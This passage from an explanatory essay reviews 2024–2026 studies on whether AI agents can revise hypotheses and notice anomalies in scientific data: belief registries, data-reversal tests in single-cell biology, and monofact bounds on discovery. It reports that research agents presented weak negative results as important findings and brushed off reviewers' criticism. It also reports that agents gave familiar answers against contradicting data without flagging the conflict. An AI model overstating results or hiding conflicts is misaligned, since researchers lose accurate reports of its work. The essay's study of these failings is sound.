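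Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the labels and was also one of the three models in the study. The others were GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, and all three were well behind the strongest models by late 2026. An agent's written reasoning may also omit things that affected its answer.

Better instructions may not be enough to correct the problem. In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps improved results on procedural tasks, but on the harder hypothesis tests, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. The choice of software surrounding the language model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's measured reasoning ability.

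A more structured system did get agents to revise their beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had a GPT-5.5 agent investigate which crystal structures a particular computer model of atomic forces would favor, and why. The agent had to record each hypothesis in a registry with a probability that it was true, and it could change that probability only by attaching evidence that passed a check. It could mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below.

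In one run, the agent proposed a textbook explanation based on the metal atoms' electrons and gave it a probability of 0.50, which the evidence lowered to 0.14. A revised version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 and became part of the final explanation. An ordinary planning agent with the same language model recorded no changes of belief, but it had no registry for recording them, so this comparison can't show whether it revised its beliefs less often.

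The agent never overturned a hypothesis to which it had given an initial probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may have tested those hypotheses too weakly. Which explanation is right matters for theoretical anomalies, because an accepted theory would also start with a high probability. Their experiments covered only three materials questions, with 10 to 20 hypotheses each.

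Agents can also give up a hypothesis too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents chose hypotheses much like those in the papers, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, although they finished with more than half their budget unspent.

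The agents also responded poorly to criticism. Automated reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to their results and continued in the same direction. The human authors rejected both papers, and another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, the agents discarded hypotheses on weak evidence and kept their research designs despite good reasons in the reviews to change them.

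### When prior knowledge hides a result

A researcher can test whether an agent follows its data by changing the data and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. They made three altered versions of the data for each question. The first kept the evidence and only shuffled or renamed entries. The second removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the third reversed it so that the data supported a different answer.

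One question asked which gene researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer was PECAM1, a standard marker of these cells. Zhang and Li either removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data or reversed it by swapping PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 noticed when PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left."

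Zhang and Li then calculated evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent passes two more tests. It must change its answer or report a problem when the evidence is missing, and it must choose the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed. The table gives results for the 18 questions, with three runs on each version of the data.

| Language model | Correct with original data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
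|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the agents using Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The smallest Claude model, Haiku, had the lowest ordinary accuracy in the table and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Its evidence-grounded accuracy was high partly because, when evidence was missing, it often changed its answer without saying that anything was wrong. On a stricter measure that required the agent to say something was wrong, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

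Prior knowledge explains much of the gap. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the question. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about chance, while their accuracy with the data hardly changed. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could therefore analyze the data well enough, but when they recognized the genes, they often gave the answer they already expected.

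Keeping the original answer was sometimes reasonable. The hamstring question is about what researchers used in a real study, and the swap didn't change that. Even on a question about the cells themselves, an agent might have some reason to doubt the data, because a mislabeled file is much more likely than the discovery that PAX7 marks endothelial cells. But a careful scientist would report the conflict, and most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned one. The agents also followed biologically plausible reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only 67% of the time.

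An anomaly can go unnoticed in this way when the agent gives the familiar answer despite contradictory data and a reader with the same expectation doesn't question it. Standard scoring makes this worse. The benchmark always scored runs against the original answer, so those that followed the reversed evidence scored below those that ignored it nearly nine times in ten. Two language models that graded shortened records of the agents' analyses had the same bias until Zhang and Li told them to judge whether the data supported the answer.

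Hiding the names also keeps an agent from recognizing anomalies, because an anomaly is a conflict with an expectation. An agent that can't identify which gene is PAX7 can report its activity accurately but can't recognize that the result is surprising. A researcher might have one agent analyze coded data, then restore the names and compare its answer with the accepted one. Zhang and Li didn't test this arrangement.

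Zhang and Li's set of questions was small and specialized. Only 22 of the 193 questions in the original benchmark could be decided from the supplied data with a single statistic, and the data did not support the official answers to four of those. Six of the remaining 18 questions were about marker genes, a topic on which questions are especially easy to answer from memory. Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems, where prior knowledge helped little. On those, the agents' answers followed the altered data about as consistently as repeated runs on the same data agreed with each other, but few answers were accurate. An agent may therefore respond more readily to evidence in unfamiliar areas but still be too imprecise to find a small anomaly there.

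### Monofacts and new discoveries

Monofacts, the facts that appear only once in the training data, may help a model suggest things that nobody has told it. Kalai and Vempala's hallucination bound treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for correct guesses. Uzunoglu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a frontier, a set of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. For each frontier statement,

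α ≤ P(true, given the training data) ≤ β

with α above 0 and β below 1. All other unseen statements are arbitrary guesses that are almost certainly false.

A discovery is a true statement from the frontier. If every frontier statement has a 25% chance of being true, the model will generate, on average, one discovery for every three frontier falsehoods. If the chances range from α to β, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). Conjectures that are more likely to be true improve the ratio, but they tend to be closer to what scientists already know.

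Uzunoglu and colleagues then use the monofact rate of a training set of n documents to bound the probability that the model generates a discovery. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

expected discovery ≥ α(1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n))

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, and s measures how greatly falsehoods outnumber truths there. The upper bound says that a well-calibrated model can't make many discoveries if its training data has few monofacts. The lower bound says that it must make some if there are many monofacts and most of its new statements stay on the frontier. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, α is 0.1, β is 0.5, ρ is 0.5 and the other terms are negligible. Discoveries should then make up between 1% and 10% of the model's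 output.

α and β are hard to estimate for a real science, so the experiments tested the trend, not the bounds. In the materials task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure without its composition, and had to propose the exact chemical formula. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. A monofact here was a combination of elements that occurred only once in training, such as iron and oxygen if the training data contained only one compound of the two.

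Uzunoglu and colleagues made training sets of equal size in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0% to 100%. With 16 attempts per question, the language model gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new formulas after training on no monofacts, 22.5% when half the examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all were. The same trend appeared with a second model, Gemma 3, and in a genomics task. The genomics task was to find the single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity in three types of human cell.

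More monofacts usually also mean more variety, so Uzunoglu and colleagues ran another test with 10,000 examples of exactly 5,000 combinations of elements. With no monofacts, each combination appeared twice. At a monofact rate of 40%, 4,000 combinations appeared once and 1,000 appeared six times. The models still made more discoveries at the higher rate. Training on the same examples three or five times removed this advantage and also made the models less well calibrated at high monofact rates.

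The gain was modest compared with the 21.3% that the model achieved without monofacts in this training. The model had already learned some chemistry from earlier training, and the question contained many clues. When tested on unseen materials from the same database copy as its training data, it produced more falsehoods along with more discoveries, as the theory predicts.

These tests measure whether models recover answers that researchers had already recorded, which makes them easy to score but very different from revising a theory. A new compound can fit accepted chemistry, just as Neptune fitted Newton's theory. The models didn't have to notice that a prediction had failed, decide what was at fault or invent a better explanation. A radical new theory might also look almost certainly false given the existing data, which would place it outside the frontier. If it needed concepts that no available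 statement expressed, the model couldn't assign it any probability.

### Whether prediction can replace theory

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that prediction from data cannot replace theory. AI systems learn from what people have already recorded, whereas people can believe something that the available data seems to contradict and then run experiments to test it. Their examples include powered flight. At the end of the nineteenth century, many failed attempts and the opinions of several eminent scientists suggested that it was impossible. The Wright brothers had a theory of what a flying machine needed, so they could divide the task into problems such as lift and steering and gather new data on each.

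Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of those texts put the Earth at the center of the universe, so the model's answers would probably have done the same. Zhang and Li's experiment is a small modern version of this problem, since their agents often followed what they had read rather than what the data supported. The orbit study supports Felin and Holweg too, because its model predicted planets' orbits well without anything like a theory of gravity.

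But people and AI differ less sharply than this suggests. An agent that runs experiments isn't limited to recorded data, and Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent rejected a textbook explanation after testing it. People can also dismiss awkward evidence, as most geologists did with the matching coastlines of the Atlantic until the late 1960s. The Wright brothers are a selective example, because many people who held theories against the evidence were wrong. Prediction can also help theorists. Mullainathan and Rambachan used a network with no theory of choice to find kinds of violation that economists seem to have missed in decades of work.

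Language models have also helped to overturn conjectures in mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. A mathematician found it with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. One valid counterexample refutes a conjecture, and other mathematicians can check it directly. In an empirical science, an agent that finds a conflict between theory and observation still has to work out its cause, which Le Verrier failed to do for Mercury's orbit.
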